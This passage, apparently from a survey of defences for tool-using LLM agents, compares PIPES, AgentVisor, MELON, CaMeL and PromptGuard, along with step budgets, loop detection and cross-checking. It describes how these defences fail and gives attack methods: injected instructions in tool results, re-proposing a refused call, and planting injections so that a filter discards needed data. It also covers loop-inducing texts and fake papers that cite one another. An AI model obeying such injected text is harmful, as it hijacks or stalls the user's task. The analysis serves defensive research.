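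The team tested PIPES with Gemma 4 31B on AgentDyn and on VitaBench, a set of tasks in food delivery, shops and travel. The attacker rewrote the text after each failure and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, which is more than most real attackers could see. PIPES cut the average attack success rate across six groups of tasks from 84.7% to 2.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 92.5% of tasks with PIPES and 90.6% without it. That difference is probably noise, because three of the groups contain only 20 tasks each.

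PIPES needs an extra LLM call for each result that requires screening, and somebody has to write the contracts. Kariyappa and colleagues expect tool developers to write them, but wrote the missing ones themselves for the tests. Trusting numerical fields also looks risky. If a merchant can enter a false number in a field such as the delivery time, the number will have the right format and become part of the evidence PIPES uses to assess everything else.

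### Checking what the agent is about to do

A defence can also inspect the proposed tool call instead of the observation. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places an auditor between the agent and its tools. The auditor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call, and a list of earlier calls with short summaries of their results. It doesn't receive the raw observations, so injected text can't reach it directly. It checks in turn whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the call's arguments match what the user specified.

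In the dentist example, a proposed booking fails the second check because the user asked only about reviews. The auditor then explains the refusal and restates the permitted goal, and the agent proposes another call. This gives the agent a chance to finish the task, whereas simply blocking the call might end the task. But the software executes the second proposal without another audit. An attacker who knew this could try to make the agent propose the booking again after a refusal.

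Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% with the defence in place and an average utility loss of 1.45%. They used AgentDojo to test injections in observations and a separate benchmark to test malicious users. All the attacks were handwritten and static. Six of the seven observation attacks were weak even without a defence, succeeding in only 2% to 4% of cases, while the seventh, AgentDojo's "important message" text, succeeded in 45%. The team left out optimised attacks, arguing that they are expensive and transfer poorly.

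The auditor has to check every tool call, so a run with 30 calls needs 30 audits. MELON, an earlier defence that also checks actions, reruns the agent with the user's request masked to see which calls come from the observation alone. In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, it made runs 2 to 3.5 times as long.

### Which defences help against disruption

A check on unauthorised actions does little to stop an agent from wasting effort. If an injection makes the dentist agent reload the reviews 30 times, each reload uses a permitted tool, serves the user's goal and has the right arguments. The auditor's history would contain the repetition, but none of the three checks tests for it. A false record can also pass the checks, as the restaurant example shows, and so can the forged comments and buttons of agent data injection.

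PIPES can remove some false records, but only those that violate a contract or contradict a more trusted source. The hesitant biography of Scott Derrickson might pass, because a biography may reasonably discuss how reliable its sources are.

RAISED aims more broadly to penalise any departure by the student from the original behaviour, so its loss would penalise needless searching as much as an unauthorised booking. For the method to work against disruption, its training data would need to include texts that cause hesitation or loops as well as texts that contain instructions. The method also depends on the clean information still being there. If an attacker replaces a true review with a false one, the agent can't recover the answer it would have given.

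Utility under attack gives some evidence on disruption, although the attacks in these tests were designed to hijack the agent. The table compares utility under attack with and without each defence. PromptGuard is a classifier. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and another model, which has no tools, reads the data.

| Defence | Agent and benchmark | Attack | Utility under attack, without → with defence |
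|---|---|---|---|
| PIPETTE | Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | Static | 44.5% → 57.9% |
| CAD | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | Adaptive | 42.1% → 49.1% |
| CAD | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | Adaptive | 30.3% → 18.5% |
| CaMeL | Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | Static | 44.5% → 37.1% |
| PromptGuard | Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | Static | 44.5% → 25.5% |

Several defences reduced hijacking but also made the agent less likely to finish the user's task under attack. According to He and colleagues, classifiers such as PromptGuard cause this drop because they discard the whole observation, including the data the user needs. An attacker who wants disruption can plant an obvious injection in a document the agent must read, so that the defence removes the document. PIPES, as tested, has the same weakness wherever several people write in a single unit, such as a shared file, because one bad sentence causes it to remove the whole unit.

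### Budgets, loop detection and cross-checking

A limit on steps or tokens is the simplest protection against wasted effort, but such limits performed poorly in two earlier experiments. OTora's attack often got past a limit on reasoning tokens per step, and that limit also stopped many benign tasks. In Zhou and Wang's tests, a step limit raised far more false alarms than their monitor of reasoning style.

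A step limit loose enough for nearly all honest tasks also leaves room for attacks. In an invented example, a typical honest task takes 5 steps, but 10% take more than 12 and 1% take more than 40. Raising the limit from 12 to 40 would reduce the share of honest tasks cut off from 10% to 1%, but it would also let an attacker make a typical task take eight times as many steps. LoopTrap's average amplification of 3.57 would turn 5 steps into about 18, well below 40. An attack that does reach a hard limit still disrupts the task, because the run ends without an answer.

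A developer could set budgets by type of task, so that looking up a dentist's reviews gets fewer steps than a literature review. When the agent reaches its budget, it could give its best answer so far or ask the user whether to continue. The two experiments don't cover these proposals, which would sometimes interrupt honest users, mostly on the long tasks for which an agent is most useful.

A more selective form of loop detection could stop an agent only when it makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result several times in a row. This would catch the dentist agent reloading an unchanged page, but it would also stop an agent waiting for a verification email or for a program to finish compiling. The developer could exempt tools that report on something in progress. An attacker could still evade the rule by making the page change slightly at each visit. Citation traps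 never trigger it, since each fake paper is a new document. Zhou and Wang's monitor compares the meaning of successive queries, which catches rewording, but similarity alone doesn't distinguish a stuck agent from a thorough one.

Cross-checking addresses false information. If each of three sources has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they err independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. But an attacker can write several of the sources. In POTEMKIN's citation traps, the fake survey and the fake papers cite one another, so checking one against the others only makes it look more credible. The agent has to know who controls each source, which PIPES is meant to supply. Of these defences, PIPES comes closest to a tested form of cross-checking, but it compares claims only with data the agent already has.

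An attacker can also exploit the extra steps needed to look for new sources. LoopTrap's texts and the hesitant biography both work by persuading the agent to verify more, and an agent with a standing rule to confirm every doubtful claim would need little persuasion. Strict checking also makes agents fail honest tasks, as the prompts to scrutinise tool outputs did in POTEMKIN's tests. A developer could limit the damage by requiring a second source only before actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment, and by giving the check its own small budget. The agent would then accept some false claims about minor matters, and an attacker could still waste the budget.
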